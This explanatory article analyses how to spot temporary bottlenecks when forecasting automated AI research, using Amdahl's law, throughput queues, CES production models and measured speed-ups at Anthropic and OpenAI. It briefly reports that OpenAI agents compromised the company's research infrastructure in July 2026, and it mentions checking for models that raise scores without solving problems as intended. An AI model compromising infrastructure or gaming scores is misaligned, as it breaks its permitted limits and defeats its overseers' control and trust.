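# How to identify temporary bottlenecks in forecasts of automated AI research

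## The automated research loop and what it means for a stage to stall it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now give their own models a growing share of this work. A better model can then help build its successor, so the work forms a research loop: choose an idea for changing how a model learns, code it, run the experiment, judge the result, merge the change into the next model, and use that model for more research.

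Forecasts of how fast the loop will run often rely on a single average for how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. That average works well if the stages speed up more or less together, but they may not. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Both can be right, because a stage with spare capacity this year may hold up the loop the next.

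### One change, from idea to next model

Suppose a researcher is working on reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. She notices that the model spends much of its time on problems it already solves every time, so she proposes skipping those and using the processor time on problems it solves about half the time. Once she has chosen this idea, she or an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, with tools such as a code editor) writes the new rule into the training software and checks that nothing else breaks.

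The team then tests the rule by training two copies of a small model, one with the rule and one without. If the result looks good, the team repeats the comparison on a larger model. These runs use experiment compute, which is processor time spent on testing research ideas rather than on training the final model or running models for users and agents. To judge the result, the team scores both copies on problems neither has seen, repeats the runs from different random starting points in case the gap was luck, and looks for signs that the model has learned to raise its score without solving the problems as intended. Merging is a separate step, in which the rule has to work alongside dozens of other changes that other people want in the same model, and someone has to approve it for the core training run. Once that run ends, the team uses the new model to work on the next idea.

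OpenAI describes much the same path for its own research and says a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a less detailed version in *Automating AI Research*, in which people take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks, find the engineering fix and scale it up again. He thinks very little of this needs rare insight.

The same idea can meet different limits as it moves from small runs to large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, while large ones are limited by the supply of processors and the length of the run. Teams remove most bugs at the small scale, but some methods help only on large models.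 One interviewee's example was training on human ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 and might do nothing for GPT-2. So a laboratory cannot always make up for a shortage of compute by running more small tests.

### How much of the loop AI does

Before agents could do much of this, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They thought forming hypotheses and interpreting results would be harder to automate, although high-level planning took up relatively little of their time. They disagreed widely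 about the pace. Two expected agents that could turn a plain-language description into a working experiment within five years, while another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The sample is tiny, but the optimists' pace has held up so far. OpenAI says it has now met its measure of an "automated research intern", which includes doing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

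The predicted order in which the stages would be automated has also held up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sets out more than sixty research tasks and a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates each. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of the task while a person supervises, and at level 5 it is autonomous. Anthropic used the same terms in its figures for August 2026. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. A Chinese news item, 东方财富网's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), adds that over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher and that Claude was fully autonomous in no part that Anthropic measured.

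Stage by stage, the picture in late 2026 is uneven:

- **Choosing.** People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. (That is a weak measure, since a plan is short whoever writes it.)
- **Coding.** Research and infrastructure code was the agents' main use in January and has grown since. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday, counting hours and not results. Hard engineering still defeats them: Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.
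- **Running.** Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, a job that Owen's interviewees had marked as easier to automate.
- **Judging and merging.** People decide which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up.

Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. People often step in on longer tasks; at OpenAI, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

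### Bottlenecks, and three ways for progress to slow

A bottleneck is a stage or input whose shortage limits the pace of the whole loop. An input binds when progress rises almost in proportion to it and hardly at all with more of the others, so 10% more of a binding input gives nearly 10% more progress. A bottleneck regime is a period in which one bottleneck sets the pace. It ends when somebody relieves the shortage or another bottleneck takes over.

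OpenAI went through a short period like this in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service that training depended on, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. Processor time spent on reinforcement learning fell sharply. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. More chips or more coding agents would not have brought the paused work back, because the company lacked an environment it trusted.

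A second restriction, on August 7, applied to only one model, Astra. Over the next week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. It is unknown whether the experiments on other models were as valuable, because the figures measure processor use and not discoveries.

A stall has a particular cause, and progress resumes once that cause goes away. This distinguishes it from two other kinds of slowdown. Under steadily diminishing returns, each gain takes more effort than the last because researchers use up the easy ideas first, which can happen even when no stage is short of anything. At a permanent ceiling, increasing every input at once would bring no further progress.

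An average taken over years cannot tell the three apart. Suppose a capability index, one score that combines many benchmarks so that models of different dates can be compared, normally rises by one point a month. Here are three invented histories with the same total after three years:

| History | Months 1 to 36 | Points gained | Points in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stall, since relieved | 1 a month, except for six months at 0.25 | 31.5 | 12 |
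| Diminishing returns | rate slides evenly from 1.25 a month to 0.5 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| Permanent ceiling | 1 a month until the middle of month 32, then 0 | 31.5 | 0 |

The average is 0.875 points a month in every row, so a forecaster who extends it predicts 10.5 points for year four whichever history is true. Using only the latest months doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who extends the rate from the middle of the stall predicts 3 points when the actual figure is 12.

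A yearly average can hide a stall completely. Six months at 0.25 points a month instead of one lose 4.5 points. If the ideas that piled up during the stall are all incorporated over the next six months, at 1.75 points a month, the yearly average is exactly one, the same as in a year without a stall. The stall still mattered to anyone who had to make a decision while it lasted.

### Amdahl's law on a ten-day cycle

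How much can a faster stage help when the others stay as they were? The standard answer is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about spreading a program over several processors. If a stage takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In a research cycle where each stage starts when the one before it ends, one change might take four days of coding, three of running experiments, two of evaluation and one of merging. Coding takes 40% of the time. If coding became eight times faster, it would take half a day, but the other stages would still take six days, so the whole cycle would shorten from ten days to six and a half.

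| | Coding | Experiments | Evaluation | Merging | Total days | Speed-up | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | coding, 40% |
| Coding 8 times faster | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.54 | experiments, 46% |
| Experiment time halved as well | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.00 | evaluation, 40% |

Making coding eight times faster speeds up the whole cycle by a factor of 1.54. Even instant coding would leave six days, a speed-up of 1.67, so a better coding model will add very little. Halving the experiment time then saves a day and a half and makes evaluation the largest part of the cycle, although evaluation is no slower than before. OpenAI describes the same effect when it states what it expects of its least automatable tasks.

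The stage that takes the largest share of the time is a good place to look for a bottleneck, though it may not be one in the strict sense. In the 6.5-day cycle, running experiments 10% faster makes the whole cycle only 4.4% faster. Experiments would have to take up nearly all of the time to be a strict bottleneck.

The law also assumes that the other stages stay fixed, but in real laboratories they change. Some of Forethought's interviewees thought that abundant AI labour could make each experiment much more informative by removing subtle bugs and stopping hopeless runs early, in which case three days of experiments would yield more than before. Other stages can also slow down. If a large volume of new code doubles the merging time from one day to two, the cycle takes 7.5 days and the speed-up drops from 1.54 to 1.33.

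The same interviewees had to imagine a company in which thirty AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought thirty times faster, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. They guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, the low guess implies that about half of the work would not speed up at all, and the high guess implies that about 5 per cent would not. The experts were in effect disagreeing about how much of the work would not speed up, and five people's guesses about a hypothetical company cannot settle that question.

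### Many projects at once

The ten-day cycle measures delay, the time one change takes to go from idea to merged result. A laboratory works on many changes at once, so its throughput, the number of changes it finishes per week, also matters. The stage with the least capacity sets the throughput of the whole loop, which is a stricter limit than Amdahl's law places on delay.

Suppose a laboratory can code 10 changes a week, run experiments for 16, evaluate 20 and merge 25. It finishes 10 a week because coding is the bottleneck. If coding becomes eight times faster, 80 changes a week are ready to test, but the laboratory finishes only 16, a gain of 60%, because experiments are now the bottleneck. Doubling coding speed again would not increase output. Doubling experiment capacity to 32 would raise output to 20, the limit set by evaluation. Increasing evaluation capacity by a quarter would then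 raise output to 25, the limit set by merging.

Delay can increase even as throughput improves. In the first week after the coding gain, 80 changes arrive for testing and 16 finish. The other 64 form a queue that takes four weeks to clear, even if no new changes arrive. A change that now takes less time to write may therefore take much longer to reach the next model.

Delay and limited throughput also have different remedies. More processors let a laboratory run more experiments at once, which raises throughput, but a three-day run may still take three days. Forethought's interviewees described both problems without separating them. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, which is a delay problem, and one pointed to a backlog of runs waiting for compute, which is a throughput problem.

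Whether delay or throughput limits progress depends on how much each idea relies on the result of the one before. Clark's cycle of scaling, breaking and fixing is limited by delay, because nobody can fix a problem before it appears. He also says that a lot of AI research consists of running variations of existing experiments with different settings. These can run in parallel, so their progress depends on throughput. Any laboratory does both kinds of work, so a forecaster needs figures for both delay and throughput.

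### The order of work

All the stage times and capacities above were invented, and a forecaster has to find the real ones. A sensible first step is to write down a model in which one input can hold back the rest, because the model determines what is worth measuring. The next is to measure how much of the speedup from faster coding is lost before it leads to better models. If little is lost, there is no stall to explain yet. If a lot is lost, the forecaster can test the possible causes separately: experiment compute; waiting time and coordination between agents; evaluation; data; and human judgement, review and merging. Those tests suggest which indicators to watch for the start and end of a regime. The last step is the forecast, which gives each stall its own probability, length and depth.

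## Writing a model in which one input can hold back the rest

The model behind most forecasts of automated research has a single input. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it makes the quality of software, *A*, improve at a speed proportional to

*A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is research effort and ^ means "to the power of". If ideas get harder to find as software improves, β is above zero. If researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, λ is below one.

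Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* and dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. Forecasters usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If *r* is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls as the software improves.

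*r* is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, which makes room for a second researcher. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and *r* is 0.63. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and *r* is 1.7.

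*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from real data by comparing the number of papers in three subfields of AI with the rate at which software in each became more efficient. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and reinforcement learning has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

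Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, partly because language models borrow ideas from other subfields. So Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year while compute grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, *r* is about 0.96. The estimates of *r* therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

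*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what the paper-based estimates would imply. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster. (A λ of 1.40 is odd, since it means that twice as many researchers achieve more than twice as much.) The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that no bottleneck appears.

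### What a single *r* leaves out

This model cannot produce a temporary stall. Its exponents are constant, so growth either keeps rising or keeps falling, whatever the value of *r*. The historical estimates of *r* come from years when labour and compute grew together, so they cannot show what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold while compute stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues think this probably makes the estimates too high for a period of fixed compute.

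The forecast also depends heavily on the form of the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if software improves at a speed of *A* × log *A* instead of a power of *A*, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. He expects any such equation to hold only over a limited range.

Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, and both definitions happen to give 1.39 with the averages above. But with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's figure is 1.3.

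### Three ways to combine labour and compute

A model can show a stall only if it splits research effort into inputs that can run short separately. Two are enough to start with. *L* is the labour speed-up, or how many times faster all staff would need to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. *C* is experiment compute as a multiple of today's. Together they determine *Y*, the research speed-up, or how many times faster the laboratory finds better algorithms and methods. All three equal 1 at the start.

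With equal weight on both inputs, the standard formulas are:

| Model | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | *Y* = *L*^½ × *C*^½ |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | *Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ) |
| Fixed proportions | *Y* = the smaller of *L* and *C* |

Under Cobb-Douglas, 10% more labour always adds about 5% to research speed, however much labour the laboratory already has. Under fixed proportions, extra labour without extra compute adds nothing. CES covers the cases in between. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1/(1−ρ). The elasticity is 1 when ρ is zero (Cobb-Douglas), 0.83 when ρ is −0.2 and 0.5 when ρ is −1, and it approaches zero (fixed proportions) as ρ falls further. Some papers report ρ and others report the elasticity, usually written σ, so it helps to check which one a number refers to.

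For any ρ below zero, CES has a ceiling. Hold *C* at 1 and let *L* grow. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labour term vanishes and leaves

*Y* = (½)^(1/ρ).

The ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1. When ρ = −0.2, the exponent is −5 and the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. Doubling compute doubles the ceiling, but adding labour doesn't change it.

| Labour speed-up, compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −1 | Fixed proportions |
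|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.77 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.99 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.4 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 2 | 1 |

At a labour speed-up of 4, the first two models differ by 5%, which is much less than the uncertainty in published estimates of research speed. At 10, they differ by only 12%. Both fit the past few years about equally well, so a forecaster may pick the simpler one without noticing that it has no ceiling. The model with ρ = −1 differs clearly from the other two even at small speed-ups.

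In a forecast that gives dates, the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, because the two models already differ by a factor of three. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the choice hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but that threshold is too high for such a forecast.

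The weights deserve as much attention as ρ. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. If that is also its weight in the formula, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

### Working out when compute binds

Whether compute binds depends on its elasticity, the percentage rise in *Y* for a 1% rise in *C*. For CES, start from

ln *Y* = (1/ρ) × ln(½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)

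and differentiate with respect to ln *C*. The result is *C*^ρ / (*L*^ρ + *C*^ρ), or 1/(1 + *L*^ρ) when compute stays at 1.

With ρ = −0.2, the elasticity for compute starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.61 at a labour speed-up of 10 and 0.72 at 100. With ρ = −1, it is already 0.91 at 10. Under Cobb-Douglas, it stays at 0.5. The elasticities for labour and compute add up to 1, so labour's falls by as much as compute's rises.

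Suppose a forecaster says that compute binds once its elasticity reaches 0.9. With ρ = −1, this happens at a labour speed-up of 9, when research is 1.8 times faster than at the start. With ρ = −0.2, it happens at a labour speed-up of about 59,000, when research is 19 times faster. So a laboratory can be far below its ceiling, with no strict bottleneck, and still get less and less from each additional agent.

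There is a cheap way to look for these differences. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. At a labour speed-up of 10, the models predict quite different answers:

| Model | Twice the labour adds | Twice the compute adds |
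|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 41% | 41% |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 29% | 51% |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 5% | 83% |
| Fixed proportions | 0% | 100% |

Managers' guesses will be noisy, but the question helps distinguish the first two models better than the level of research speed does. Doubling both inputs adds 100% to research speed in every row, because these formulas have constant returns to scale. An answer well below 100% suggests something else is in short supply.

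### What a ceiling does to *r*

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES formula inside the growth model and derive when software progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, *r* still has to exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* by a labour weight of one third gives values between 0.4 and 0.63, all below 1.

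When the elasticity is below 1, *r* doesn't matter, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They estimated the elasticity at four laboratories as either 2.58 or about zero, depending on how they counted compute, so their estimates don't yet settle which condition applies.

The condition also concerns the long run, but forecasting a stall requires knowing its timing. Once compute alone limits research effort, that effort stops growing and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−β). With β at about 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the last. If one doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two would take 9 and 18 months, compared with 3.4 and 2.6 months in the calculation by Chan and colleagues.

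New compute ends such a stall. Take a laboratory with ρ = −1 and a labour speed-up of 10, which does research 1.82 times as fast as before. Better agents raise the labour speed-up to 20, but research speed rises only to 1.90. Then a new data centre quadruples experiment compute, and research speed jumps to 6.67 with no change in the agents. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat period would have missed the jump, and one who knew only *r* would have had no reason to expect either.

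### Adding people, inference and data

Cunningham and colleagues extend the model by drawing the research loop as a graph, with an elasticity on every arrow. People, experiment compute, inference compute (which runs the research agents) and the capabilities of current models all help produce better algorithms. Better algorithms then combine with training compute and data to produce more capable models, which are used in further research. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives its strength, so a low elasticity on any one arrow weakens the whole loop.

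Data enters the graph at a different point from the research inputs. A laboratory short of experiment compute finds fewer algorithmic improvements, while one short of data may still find them but get less capable models from them than it expected. A forecaster who tracks algorithmic efficiency and model capability separately can therefore tell whether to look for the bottleneck in the research or in the training of models.

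The three research inputs can also run short together. Here is an invented laboratory that gives them equal weight in a CES formula with ρ = −1:

| Change | Research speed | Elasticity: people | Elasticity: experiments | Elasticity: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ten times the inference compute | 1.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Three times the experiment compute as well | 2.09 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

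After the first change, people and experiment compute jointly hold research back. Increasing either one alone by 10% would raise research speed by only 4.5%, while increasing both by 10% would raise it by 9.5%. Someone who tested one input at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither is a bottleneck. Once experiment compute triples, people become the main limit.

Elasticities are hard to find, but spending offers a first guess. If a laboratory spends its money well, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for laboratories' spending on research inference, but they cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending shares from two years ago are therefore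 a poor guide.

They then calibrate the whole loop. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate without growth in people or compute, each extra point then has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

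The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimate their own speed-up at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold speed-up over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

This is again an average over a period in which things changed. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising. The calibration is therefore decent evidence about the whole period but weak evidence about its last few months.

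Their model also allows for what they call growth spurts. Suppose a training system consists of two necessary processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.82 times as efficient, and reducing its compute use to zero would make the system twice as efficient. (These numbers are familiar because adding the two amounts of compute is equivalent to using the CES formula with ρ = −1.) This limit applies to efficiency itself rather than the speed of research, so progress from this source stops altogether until AI starts to help with the other process.

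### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks more closely at the limit that people set. In his model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. If AI can do a share *a* of them, then however much AI labour is available, research effort cannot exceed

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone.

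Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61. The ceiling is then 3.7 with 40% of tasks automated and 62 with 80% automated, so a shortage of people is a temporary bottleneck as long as AI keeps taking over tasks. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), the ceiling at 40% would be 1.67. This equals the limit from instant coding in the ten-day cycle because Amdahl's law is the fixed-proportions case of this formula.

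Tadepalli estimates two values of *r* instead of one. The efficiency *r* measures how fast a fixed stock of chips comes to supply more AI labour, and is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The capability *r* measures how fast the ceiling from human-only tasks rises, and is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Acceleration can last only if both exceed 1, and the efficiency *r* was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. This suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to be the long-run limit than the tasks left to people. However, the only compute in his model is inference compute, so the model cannot show a stall caused by a lack of experiments.

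### Which model to use, and how a wrong choice shows

Assuming that inputs are needed in fixed proportions is often accurate enough for a stall that lasts weeks, like the one at OpenAI in July. Waiting time can also hold back the other inputs, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* includes a separate parameter for limits on parallel work. If progress continues at a reasonable rate while the supposedly essential input is short, the assumption of fixed proportions was wrong.

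Cobb-Douglas is more plausible over long periods. In estimates for the wider economy, inputs replace each other more easily in the long run, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Forethought's note on compute suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks, though nobody has observed this. Under Cobb-Douglas, each input's share of spending stays constant. If agents get cheaper and more plentiful but compute's share of research spending keeps climbing, labour is replacing compute less easily than Cobb-Douglas implies, and the forecast is too fast.

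CES suits the period in between, from about one year to several, which most forecasts of temporary stalls cover. It contains the other two models as special cases, so a forecaster can account for new evidence by changing one parameter, ρ, instead of rebuilding the forecast. But ρ is hard to estimate. Forethought reports economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, mostly from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while forecasts of automated research apply them to changes by factors of thousands.

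Those estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the input the formula holds fixed may be growing. Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely because lower values imply ceilings it finds implausibly low. This range is a judgement that draws on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement.

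A low ceiling is easy to refute. If a laboratory does research three times faster on unchanged compute, then ρ = −1 with equal weights is wrong. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast doesn't test this, because laboratories have been adding compute too. A high ceiling is much harder to refute, so for the next year or two it makes sense to run the forecast with ρ at both −0.2 and −1. At a labour speed-up of 10, research is 2.8 times faster with ρ = −0.2 and 1.8 times faster with ρ = −1, and a careful measurement could detect that difference.

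## Measuring how much speed is lost between faster coding and better models

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Much of this difference is expected, because researchers do more than write code, experiments need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which coding agents don't speed up. A forecaster has to estimate this expected loss of speed first, because only a larger loss points to a bottleneck.

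### Labour, research and overall speed-up

The labour speed-up, *L*, covers everything staff do, including meetings and thinking. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt stresses that having *L* times as many employees would be much less useful than having everyone work *L* times faster.

The overall speed-up is how many times faster a laboratory's models improve, counting training compute as well as the better methods that the research speed-up measures. Greenblatt connects the three with two formulas:

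research speed-up = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

overall speed-up = ⅔ × research speed-up + ⅓

*C* is experiment compute relative to what the laboratory would have had anyway, so it equals 1 if AI changes only the labour. The ⅓ is the share of progress that comes from scaling up training runs, which continues at its old pace. The first formula is the Cobb-Douglas model with slightly unequal weights. Greenblatt finds labour weights as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, and he relies on the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold.

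Lines of code and the share of work done by AI don't measure any of these speed-ups. Suppose a team that used to write 100 functions a week by hand now writes 20 by hand while its agents write 180, so AI does 90% of the coding and output has doubled. The team has gained a lot if the extra functions are as useful as the old ones and take little checking. But if nobody needs the extra functions, and checking the agents' work takes as long as writing the old code did, the labour speed-up is 1, even though AI still does 90% of the coding and output has still doubled. For the same reason, nobody can convert the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" into a speed-up without knowing how long people spend directing Claude and checking its work.

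### From merged code to better models

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the labour speed-up implied by the eightfold rise in merged code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI helps only with coding. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the speed-up is then 8^½, or about 2.83. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

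The estimated labour speed-up barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers with faster tools shift their time out of coding, and an eightfold rise in total code requires coding to be about 23 times faster per hour. If code replaces other work easily, they spend more time coding, and 4.8 times faster is enough. The labour speed-up is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. These figures are close partly by luck, because the two effects cancel best when output has grown about 7.4-fold.

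Kwa's calculation can also be used to test whether researchers' thinking and planning time is a strict bottleneck. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and planning, a researcher who spent half her time coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time, so the eightfold rise at Anthropic would be impossible. Thinking and planning time is therefore not a strict bottleneck there, provided that researchers write only code worth writing.

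That condition is doubtful when the shortage comes later in the loop. A researcher knows how she spends her day, but she may not see a queue for processors or a backlog of results to evaluate. She can keep merging code that seems worthwhile even when the lab lacks the capacity to test it. Kwa's test is therefore decent evidence about researchers' time but weak evidence about compute or evaluation.

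Greenblatt's formulas turn Kwa's labour figures into research and overall speed-ups:

| Assumption about the code | Labour | Research | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much, worth the same per line | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| The same, and AI makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.22 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 | 1.59–1.71 | 1.39–1.48 |
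| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 | 1.27–1.33 |

In the first row, the factor of eight shrinks to about 1.5 without any bottleneck. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of overall progress. Kwa compares this threshold with his figure of 1.77, which covers only the research speed-up, and concludes that staff would have to work about 3.5 times faster to reach it. Including the slower third of progress raises that requirement to 5.3 times.

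### Why the code figure may overstate the gain

Verbosity is the easiest problem to measure. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. The 1.83 in the table is Kwa's central estimate from that range, which he calls sketchy. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of this growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025 and, as far as he can tell, the newer models are not much wordier.

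Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching long agent runs, or a second version of all of a project's statistics for one check. If AI makes such code more than twenty times faster to write and it is worth 5–20% as much as ordinary code, the line count can rise sharply while research hardly speeds up. A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's note described this in product work, where people test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

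Kwa's third worry is that researchers may code more than is good for the research because coding with agents is fun. He still thinks the labour speed-up from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. By Greenblatt's formulas, a labour speed-up of 2.5 gives an overall speed-up of 1.44.

A laboratory could run tests to distinguish between these explanations. To measure verbosity directly, it could have agents rewrite a sample of old human code and compare the line counts. It could also check what share of the code merged last quarter has since been used in any experiment. A low share would mean either that the code was barely useful or that a later stage was at capacity. A long queue for experiments would suggest the second.

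### What METR measured at Anthropic

The chain so far predicts the overall speed-up from one early stage of the loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that speed-up at the end. Over 11 weeks ending in late October, a small team studied Anthropic's internal data, including training compute, staffing, surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to models and free use of them.

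The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that progress on this index has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Using a broader set of evidence, including some that Anthropic redacted, METR estimates that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for this estimate as about 1.3 to 3.

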